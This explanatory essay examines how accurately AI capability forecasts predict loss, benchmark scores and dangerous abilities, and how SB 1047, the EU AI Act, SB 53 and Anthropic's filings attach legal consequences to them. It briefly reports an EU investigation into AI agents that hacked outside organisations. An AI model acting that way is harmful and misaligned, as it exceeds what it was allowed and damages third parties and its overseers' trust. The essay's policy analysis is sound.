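# Are AI capability forecasts accurate enough to carry legal consequences?

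## What a capability forecast is and how it can be wrong

A capability forecast is a developer's or regulator's statement, made before or during an AI model's training, of what the finished model will be able to do. A useful forecast includes a probability or a range, such as a 90% chance that a planned model will score between 55 and 75 out of 100 on a programming test. Developers make forecasts to plan their work, since a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build. Governments want them because some laws and company safety policies require extra precautions once a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, and some of those precautions do little good unless they start before training does. Protection against theft is the clearest example, because a thief can copy a model as soon as it exists, even before anyone has tested it.

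A developer may therefore owe duties based on a prediction. Whether that is reasonable depends on how far off such predictions tend to be, and in which direction.

### How developers build a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. The developer first collects and cleans data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by processing an enormous number of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer makes the base model more useful. They may train it further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, rewarding good outputs such as a correct answer to a maths problem. The developer then connects the model to other software, such as web search, memory and programs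 that let it plan and act over many steps. After deploying the system, the developer usually keeps updating it.

Ability can grow at each of these stages. According to the same report, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra computing power at the time of use, and less from model size alone. A forecast made before pretraining must therefore allow for choices the developer may not make until months later.

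*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) notes that a developer can estimate the computing power for a training run in advance, but can test the model's capabilities only during and after the run. A rule that applies before training therefore has to rest on either a forecast or a proxy, meaning something measurable now that tends to go along with ability later. The usual proxy is computing power, or compute. Others include the number of users and a model's demonstrated impact, but as Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out, many of them can be measured only after deployment, when it is too late to catch a danger.

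Compute is also an imperfect measure of risk, because better algorithms let developers build risky models with less of it, and some very large models have only harmless abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an industry document, therefore treats compute thresholds as an initial filter at best. A compute threshold also contains a crude forecast that models above it are more likely to be dangerous than models below it. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators could roughly predict a new model's abilities from its inputs under the pretraining-led approach of recent years.

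In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) proposed that developers include forecasts in what they disclose. Before a large training run, a company would state how much compute it expected to use, what capability level it expected, and whether the model was likely to approach a risk threshold. Outsiders could check these figures against the size of the dataset and the length of the run, and ask questions if they were inconsistent. Belfield did not expect the forecasts to be exact, and wanted developers to keep watching for surprises during training.

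### Four things to forecast

"Capability forecast" can cover predictions of very different difficulty. The easiest thing to predict is the compute a training run will use, which is not itself a capability. Developers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) includes a standard approximation, in which compute equals six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer chooses both inputs, so large errors should be rare.

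Which compute to count is still open to argument. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. That reason has since weakened. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining, and warned that reasoning training could soon make up most of the total.

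Pretraining loss comes next in difficulty. It measures how badly the model predicts text not seen in training, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute. The formulas fitted to that decline are the scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and adds that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

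Loss is convenient to forecast but awkward to use in a law. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for using it as a shared measure across developers. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities once the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". A forecast of loss could therefore be exactly right without telling a regulator what a model will be able to do. Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, observes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token without making them any better at prediction.

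A benchmark score, the result on a fixed set of test questions, is harder to forecast than loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the difficulty to how models spread probability among the wrong answers, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40%. If the three wrong answers get 20% each, the model gets the question right. If one of them gets 45%, the model gets it wrong. A forecaster must therefore predict both the probability of the right answer and how the rest will be split among the particular wrong answers.

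Post-training also makes capabilities harder to forecast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. More generally, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence of large differences between models trained with similar amounts of compute.

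The hardest target to forecast is a dangerous real-world ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Even measurements of this ability in a finished model are unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because, even with the finished models available to test, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Part of the difficulty was elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. A model may fail a test only because the testers used the wrong prompts or tools.

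If a law penalises a miss, meaning an outcome outside the forecast's range, the two sides have to agree on what the outcome was. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) sets out three requirements for forecasts of when AI will cross some threshold: the target needs a workable definition, the observations have to be comparable, and the stated uncertainty has to allow for changes in the measuring instrument. A named benchmark run under fixed conditions can come close to meeting these requirements. A target such as "able to assist a weapons programme" fits the law's purpose much better but falls well short of them.

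Risk is one step further from compute than capability is, because harm also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, each imperfectly. If each correlation were 0.8 and the errors at the different links were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise ranks capabilities as an imperfect guide to risk and compute as a poorer one.

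### Bias, spread and calibration

Forecasts can be wrong in two basic ways, through bias and through spread. Bias is a tendency to miss in one direction. If three models score 7, 8 and 9 points above their forecasts, the bias is 8 points, and the forecaster can remove most of the error next time by adding 8. Spread is the scatter of the errors around their average. A forecaster who is 10 points too high, then 10 too low, then about right has no bias, but has no simple way to correct the errors. For safety rules, the worrying bias is one that underestimates what models will be able to do.

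OpenAI's figures show how such a bias can appear without warning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the published log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the old line by nine months would have expected a drop of less than 0.02, while the new rate implies nearly 0.12. Every forecast along the old line would have underestimated the drop. That line is a trend over calendar time and uses no information about the size or design of a particular run, so its error shouldn't be blamed on scaling laws. But a regulator outside the company might have had little other information to base a forecast on.

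A forecaster is well calibrated if their 90% ranges contain the outcome 90% of the time. Calibration is different from precision, since a range of 0 to 100 on a 100-point test always contains the score but is useless. The more common fault is overconfidence, which means giving ranges that are too narrow. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models forecast numerical quantities, the best model's 90% ranges contained the true value only 79.1% of the time.

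Overconfidence of that size is hard to detect in a short record. If a forecaster's ranges contain 79% of outcomes in the long run and misses are independent, the forecaster has about a one-in-three chance of missing at most once in ten forecasts, and so of looking well calibrated. A regulator with only a handful of a developer's past forecasts could easily be misled.

Some overconfidence comes from building the range incorrectly. A forecaster may refit a curve to resampled data many times and base the range on how much the curve moves. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that this range captures uncertainty about the curve but leaves out how far a new model may fall from it, and that it shrinks as the data grow. The standard remedy is conformal prediction, which uses past errors. The forecaster sets aside some training runs in the direction of the extrapolation, such as the larger ones,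 and predicts their loss from the rest. The middle 90% of the errors then gives a 90% range to place around the next forecast. This method assumes that the next run resembles the ones set aside. If a developer changes the training recipe, that assumption fails, and even a carefully built range can be too narrow.

### Error that nobody could have avoided

A developer can avoid some forecast errors, such as those caused by choosing a poor equation or running too few small experiments. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed studies of scaling laws and found that they differed in the equation, the training set-up and the method of fitting, any of which can change the fitted law and the conclusions. Irreducible error is the part of a forecast's error that no method available at the time would have removed.

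The statistical model of Cai and colleagues separates uncertainty that more data can reduce from uncertainty that would remain. It expresses a benchmark score as a fraction between 0 and 1 that varies around an expected value μ, with variance μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), where a higher φ means more consistent scores on that benchmark. If the expected score is 0.6 and φ is 50, the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 7 points out of 100, even if the forecaster knows μ and φ exactly. Data from more model families improve the estimates of μ and φ but do not remove those 7 points. The statistical model also gives each family of AI models its own hidden efficiency at turning inputs into ability, which a forecaster cannot observe for a family that does not exist yet.

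Cai and colleagues tested the approach on hundreds of openly available models and twelve benchmarks. They found that separate patterns for each skill, varying across benchmarks and model families, described the results better than a single law did. Better curve-fitting alone is therefore unlikely to remove all the error from an outsider's forecast of a new family's scores. A developer may be able to avoid some of the remaining error by using private results from its own small runs.

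### Distance from the threshold

Whether a forecast is good enough depends on how close it is to the legal threshold as well as on the size of its error. Suppose a law requires extra precautions for any model that scores 70 or more on a test. A developer forecasts 30 for one model and 65 for another, and both score 10 points higher than forecast. The first scores 40, far below the threshold, so the error is harmless. The second scores 75, so the developer has trained it without precautions that the law required.

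The table gives the chance that a model will reach the threshold of 70 despite a forecast below it. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve and uses the standard deviation as the spread.

| Forecast score | Spread 5, no bias | Spread 10, no bias | Spread 10, forecasts 5 too low on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | practically zero | 0.003% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 0.003% | 2% | 7% |
| 65 | 16% | 31% | 50% |

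A forecast of 30 can support a legal decision even if it comes from the least accurate forecaster in the table, but at 65, halving the spread still leaves roughly a one-in-six chance of being wrong. The very small probabilities of error may be too low, because a new training method can produce a jump that would be almost impossible under a bell curve. Forecasts can also be too high. If a model is forecast to score 75 but scores 65, its developer will have paid for precautions that the law did not require.

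Three questions would help a legislator more than a general verdict on whether forecasts are accurate: how large the errors are for the target the law names, how much of that error the developer could have avoided, and how much accuracy each kind of legal consequence needs. On the last question, Heim and Koessler offer a sensible starting rule, which is that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final requirements. Many false alarms can be acceptable when the consequence is a duty to notify a regulator, but a fine for a wrong forecast needs much stronger evidence, both that the forecast missed and that the developer could have done better.

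## Where law has attached consequences to capability forecasts

A law can attach three consequences to a capability forecast. It can make duties depend on the forecast, so that a developer who predicts a harmless model may skip precautions that others must take. It can hold the developer liable for a false or careless statement, depending on what they knew and how they reasoned. Or it can penalize the developer because the model turned out differently from the forecast, however good the reasoning was.

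Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53, both now in force, penalises a developer simply because its forecast was wrong. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, came closest to doing so. It mainly used forecasts to determine whether legal duties applied, as does the AI Act's requirement to notify regulators of large training runs. SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice and Anthropic's recent securities filings mainly concern the quality of a developer's statements.

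### SB 1047 and the forecast before training

The 20 March 2024 version of California's SB 1047 would have applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and to any other model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, analysis for an April 2024 hearing).

Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it made any of these significantly easier to cause: mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same amount of damage from a model acting on its own in ways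 that would be criminal for a human; or other threats of similar severity.

The developer had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for changes after training. A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data). Developers therefore had to forecast a dangerous real-world ability, which is the hardest kind of target to forecast.

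A developer who made the determination certified it under penalty of perjury and sent it, with the reasons, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. A developer who could not make it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down and follow a written safety protocol. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not start training. Otherwise, the developer had to test the model after training and could make the determination then if the tests went well.

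A developer that was unsure of its forecast did not have to rely on it, because it could take the precautions, train the model and make the determination afterwards. But a developer that confidently forecast low capability avoided the cost of the safeguards. This gave developers a reason to underestimate capability, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

A developer whose determination proved wrong still counted as complying if it had made the error in good faith, reported it within 30 days of completing training, and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements. A developer that had relied on an unreasonable determination did not have this protection. The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later violations. If those costs were $500 million,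 the maximum penalties would be $50 million and $150 million.

The bill came closest to penalising inaccurate forecasts with its 30-day limit for reporting errors, which ran from the end of training rather than from the discovery of the error. Suppose a developer finished training on 1 March after an honest and careful forecast, and outside testers found a hazardous capability on 10 April. The developer could no longer report the error in time, and the attorney general could argue that it had trained the model without the required safeguards. Even a developer who reported in time had to stop using an expensive new model. This was a sensible safety measure, but it burdened developers however carefully they had forecast.

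### The dispute over prison, and the veto

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that developers could go to prison for failing to predict what their models could do. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, not an honest mistake.

Wiener was mostly right. Under California's Penal Code, perjury means wilfully stating as true something that one knows to be false, and it carries up to four years in prison. But the critics had a point, because the code also treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. Nobody knows that a forecast is true, so a careful executive would have certified the company's conclusion and the evidence for it, which the company could know, and stated the uncertainty.

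Legislators revised the forecast requirement several times. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the bill's text as of 5 June, replaced the positive safety determination with a "limited duty exemption". Instead of excluding the possibility of a hazardous capability, a developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not have one or come close, a standard that explicitly did not require full or practical certainty. Legislators had also removed expected benchmark performance from the definition of a covered model, which now depended on compute and on a training cost above $100 million. The perjury clause and the 30-day rule remained.

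Under the June text, a developer could claim the exemption if its model was no more capable overall than an existing model that either was exempt itself or fell outside the bill's scope and manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities. This replaced an open-ended prediction about disasters with a comparison, which is easier to make and to check. The change would have helped companies that were catching up more than those at the frontier, because a model more capable than all earlier ones could not have qualified by comparison. It could also have spread errors, because if one exempt model turned out to be dangerous, every exemption that relied on it would have been wrong too.

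Legislators later dropped the exemption, so a forecast could no longer release a developer from its duties, and in August they removed the criminal penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he objected to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, rather than to forecasting, because a law with that focus could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

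### The AI Act's compute notification

The AI Act relies on a much easier prediction, that of how much compute a model's training will use. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or of learning that it will be met. According to the Act's preamble, developers allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends whether they will exceed the threshold.

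A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data, for example, needs about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so its developer knows from the plan that it must notify the Commission. If a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later decides to extend it by a quarter, that decision takes it over the notification threshold, and it can notify the Commission then. A penalty for failing to notify would therefore rarely punish a developer for bad luck.

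Capability matters again when the developer notifies the Commission, because the developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the compute used. This argument resembles a positive safety determination under SB 1047, but the Commission decides whether to accept it. Under SB 1047, the developer made that decision itself and answered for it later.

### Estimates under the EU Code of Practice

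Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk have further duties, such as assessing and reducing those risks. They can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, explicitly requires signatories to make forecasts. Under Measure 1.1, each signatory writes a safety framework that divides risks into tiers and describes the safeguards each tier needs. For each of these risks, the signatory must also estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on aggregate forecasts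 made with other developers. The signatory must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a tier could look like. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it for a hypothetical developer. One tier covers models that succeed half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A developer whose models had not reached that level might estimate a 20% chance of reaching it within six months and a 60% chance within a year.

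If the model arrived in three months, the developer would not automatically have broken the Code. The Code requires only an estimate based on what the signatory reasonably foresees, and it states that the EU's AI Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change. Once a model is on the market, the signatory must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. A developer with no serious basis for its estimate would be in a weaker position, because the Code requires a justification.

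The duty does not reward precision. A signatory can protect itself by giving a very wide range, or it can give a single date with no probability, which makes calibration impossible to check. But signatories must give the AI Office unredacted copies of their frameworks and every update, so over several years the office could compare each company's estimates with what happened.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

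The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties. By October the EU was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). That investigation concerns AI agents that hacked outside organisations, not the accuracy of forecasts.

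### California's good-faith standard

California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law does not require a developer to decide before training whether a model will be dangerous. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, calls it far weaker than SB 1047 and notes that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53.

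The ban on misleading statements exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company publishes a forecast that its next model will give novices no meaningful help with biological weapons, but the model does. If the company had tested smaller versions, allowed for later improvements and described its uncertainty, the exemption should protect it. If its staff had private results suggesting otherwise, it did not act in good faith. If it sincerely believed the forecast but had done no relevant tests, a court could find the statement unreasonable.

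This standard judges a forecast by the evidence available when the developer made it. To apply it, a court needs to know what evidence the developer had and what a competent forecaster would have done with it. Developers hold most of that evidence, and forecasting methods still vary too much for the second question to have a settled answer.

### Anthropic's threshold and its securities filings

Anthropic's filings for its planned public offering contain a capability forecast that could have legal consequences. The forecast concerns a threshold in the company's voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions.

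One way to meet the threshold is for AI to make the company's models improve twice as fast as at baseline. Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. Anthropic must "observe or expect" such a doubling, so a forecast alone can trigger the threshold.

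In its original filing, on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It said it had reached this conclusion from its general pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not from observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future progress.

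A good reason to let expectations count is that a benchmark can show faster progress only after researchers have built the faster-improving models, so a company that waits for that evidence will take its precautions late. The evidence can also be hard to interpret. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw an unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. If experts with access to the data cannot agree on whether a threshold has been crossed, a court would struggle to decide whether a forecast about it was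 wrong.

The November forecast is even harder for outsiders to check. As Zinner notes, Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, so almost no outcome could prove the forecast wrong. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

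Under the company's policy, meeting the threshold triggers voluntary plans to record critical AI development work, look for threats from staff and AI systems, and test models more systematically for dangerous behaviour. The legal exposure comes from the filings, because investors can sue over materially false or misleading statements in a prospectus, although US securities law protects some forward-looking statements. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total.

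SB 1047 would have given developers a reason to predict low capability, since doing so could have let them avoid safeguards. Securities law gives companies selling shares a reason to warn of high capability early, because they generally face more legal risk from omitting a serious danger than from giving a warning that proves unnecessary. Neither incentive makes forecasts more accurate, but a bias toward predicting high capability is better for safety.

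### How a miss could still break the law

The AI Act allows the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models only for intentional or negligent failures. These include breaking the Act's obligations, giving misleading answers to a formal request, refusing access to a model and ignoring an order. Neither the Act nor SB 53 penalizes an honest and careful forecast that turns out to be wrong.

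A wrong forecast could still lead a developer to break another rule. SB 53 penalises large developers that fail to follow their own published frameworks, and its good-faith exemption covers only statements. In METR's example framework, the developer promises that before it develops a model that reaches the hacking tier, it will have security that would stop most attackers from stealing the model. Suppose a company made that promise in California, reasonably forecast that its next model would fall short of the tier, and trained it with weaker security. If the model reached the tier, the forecast would have been lawful, but the company would have broken its promise, and the attorney general could seek a penalty without showing that the forecast was careless.

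A company could avoid this risk by promising stronger security only for models it *expects* to reach the tier. If a model then reached the tier unexpectedly, the company would have kept its promise, but the dangerous model would be easier to steal.

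## The case that capabilities can be forecast before training

Developers nearly always train much smaller models and extrapolate from them before committing to a very large training run. The people who build these forecasting methods want them for safety as well as budgeting. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls accurate forecasts of future capabilities important for safety and says the company hopes that registering them before large training runs will become a common goal in the field.

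Pretraining loss follows a simple formula, and this is the best-tested part of the case. A newer and more contested claim is that scores on many benchmarks also follow one, including some benchmarks on which small models fail almost completely.

### Forecasting loss

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, give the usual scaling law for models whose developers have divided compute well between size and data:

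L(C) = E + A × (C/C₀)^(−γ)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a reference amount of compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A is how far the loss is above E at C₀, and γ sets how fast that gap shrinks as compute grows. A developer trains several small models, finds the values of E, A and γ that best fit their losses, and then enters the compute of the planned run to predict its loss.

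Suppose the floor is 1.5 and a model trained with 10^20 FLOP has a loss of 2.5, which is 1.0 above the floor. If γ is 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies that distance by about 0.89. At 10^23 FLOP the distance is about 0.71, so the forecast loss is 2.21. Small runs can inform a forecast for a large one because each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the floor.

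OpenAI used a formula of this kind to forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. It fitted the formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training started, without using any partial results. OpenAI reported that the forecast was highly accurate, and its graph shows GPT-4 on the fitted line.

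Academic researchers have had similar success predicting loss on a smaller scale. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models on three datasets for *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters to within 0.7%, using a formula fitted to runs that together used one three-hundredth as much compute. They trained the larger model on far more text than its size called for, as many developers now do to make models cheaper to run. The formula therefore held for a training plan unlike most of those used to fit it.

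A fitted law applies only to the recipe it was fitted to, however. Chen and colleagues found that some architectures change γ as well as shifting the curve, although researchers have generally assumed that architecture does not affect γ. Their best design reached a standard model's loss with 1.55 times less compute at 10^20 FLOP, and they project that the advantage will widen to 2.7 times at 10^25 FLOP. A developer who switched to such a design but kept the old law would therefore underestimate the new model's performance, and the error would grow with the size of the run. The developer could avoid this error by fitting a new law to small models of the new design. When Chen and colleagues did this, a model trained with eight times the compute of the largest run used in the fit fell on the predicted curve.

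### From loss to test scores

A threshold in a law or safety policy usually concerns what a model can do, so a forecaster has to predict test scores, not just loss. GPT-4 is again an early example. OpenAI forecast its pass rate on HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises, using models with at most one thousandth of its compute. OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, which changes more smoothly than the pass rate itself.

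OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training ended. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI says its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. This is unusually good evidence because OpenAI forecast the performance of a frontier model in advance. But the method needed problems that small models could solve at least occasionally, and a regulator would care most about problems that small models couldn't solve at all.

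Since then, researchers have developed a two-step method that covers more kinds of test. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, begin by predicting a model's "task loss", which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answers to a particular test. They use the same sort of formula as for ordinary loss, but with separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

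L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They then convert task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

With k negative, accuracy rises as loss falls. A model with a very high task loss scores about b, the accuracy expected from guessing, and one with a very low task loss scores close to a + b. The curve is steepest at its midpoint, L₀. It has this shape because a weak model gains little from small improvements, a middling model gains a lot, and a strong model has few questions left to get right.

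Bhagia and colleagues fitted both formulas to 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the compute used for the two models whose scores they wanted to predict, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training the larger one took about 200 times as much compute as training the biggest of the small models. On four of eight multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the predictions for both models were within 2 points of the actual scores. Across all eight tests, the average error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion-parameter model.

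Much of the error came from tests with noisy scores. The more a small model's task loss on a test fluctuated late in training, the larger the forecast error for that test tended to be, with a correlation of 0.82. Bhagia and colleagues could measure this noise before making any forecast, so a developer could do the same to decide which forecasts need a wider range.

An error in the first step can grow in the second, and forecasts are least reliable where a capability is growing fastest. Suppose L₀ is 1.0 and k is −6 on a four-option test, where guessing scores 25% and the ceiling is 100%. If the forecast task loss is 0.90 but the true value is 0.95, the forecast score is 73% and the actual score is 68%. The same 0.05 error at a task loss of 0.30 changes the score by less than half a percentage point.

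Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, avoid this problem by dropping the intermediate step. Their direct method relates the score Q, between 0 and 1, to compute:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

Scores on multiple-choice tests are first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. If a model scores 40% and α is 0.2, the formula gives 56% with ten times the compute and 69% with a hundred times. It gives 23% with a tenth of the compute and 10% with a hundredth. Under this formula, scores rise slowly at first, then faster, and then level off as compute grows.

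The researchers, at Apple, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on the school maths problems of GSM8K. In a comparison of methods, the direct law's average error was 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method.

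On a test of harder science questions, a two-step curve fitted the small runs better than one of the direct formulas did, but predicted the larger runs less accurately. A regulator should therefore not accept a close fit to past runs as proof that a forecast is sound.

The two groups disagree about whether it is better to predict scores in a single step. Bhagia and colleagues also tried this method, and their predictions missed by more than 30 points on average. The two groups' tests differed enough to explain much of the disagreement. Krajewski and colleagues used a different formula, extrapolated over a much shorter distance, and fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. Bhagia and colleagues had to extrapolate up to 200-fold from much weaker models. The single-step method may be the better choice for the last forecast before a large run, when a developer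 already has a fairly capable smaller model of the same design.

Forecasts with errors of this size would be accurate enough for some legal decisions. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 4 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5. A forecast 20 points below a threshold would then be accurate enough to rely on, but one 5 points below it would not.

### Why averages are easier to predict

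Gadre and colleagues also forecast test results, and found that the average over many tests was much easier to predict than any one of them. They forecast the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, using runs that together took about one twentieth of its compute. For the version trained on the RedPajama dataset, the predicted error rate averaged over 17 tasks was off by 0.05% in relative terms. On four individual tasks, the predictions were off by 5%, 8%, 14% and 26%. With the other two training datasets, the predicted average was off by 0.14% and 2.94%, while the predicted error rate on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, was off by about 80%.

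Averaging helps because forecasts that are too high on some tasks can offset forecasts that are too low on others. If the errors on 17 tasks were independent and similar in size, the error in the average would be about a quarter of the typical error on a single task. Averaging reduced the error for the RedPajama model by far more than that, which suggests some luck. When Gadre and colleagues removed the largest of the small models from the data, the error on the same average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. They had also chosen the 17 tasks partly because small models did well above chance on them.

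A law could set its threshold on a broad index of many tests, so that developers could forecast more accurately whether a planned model would cross it. But an average can hide changes in the ability the law is meant to regulate. For example, a model that improved sharply at hacking and slightly less than expected at everything else could match its forecast exactly.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

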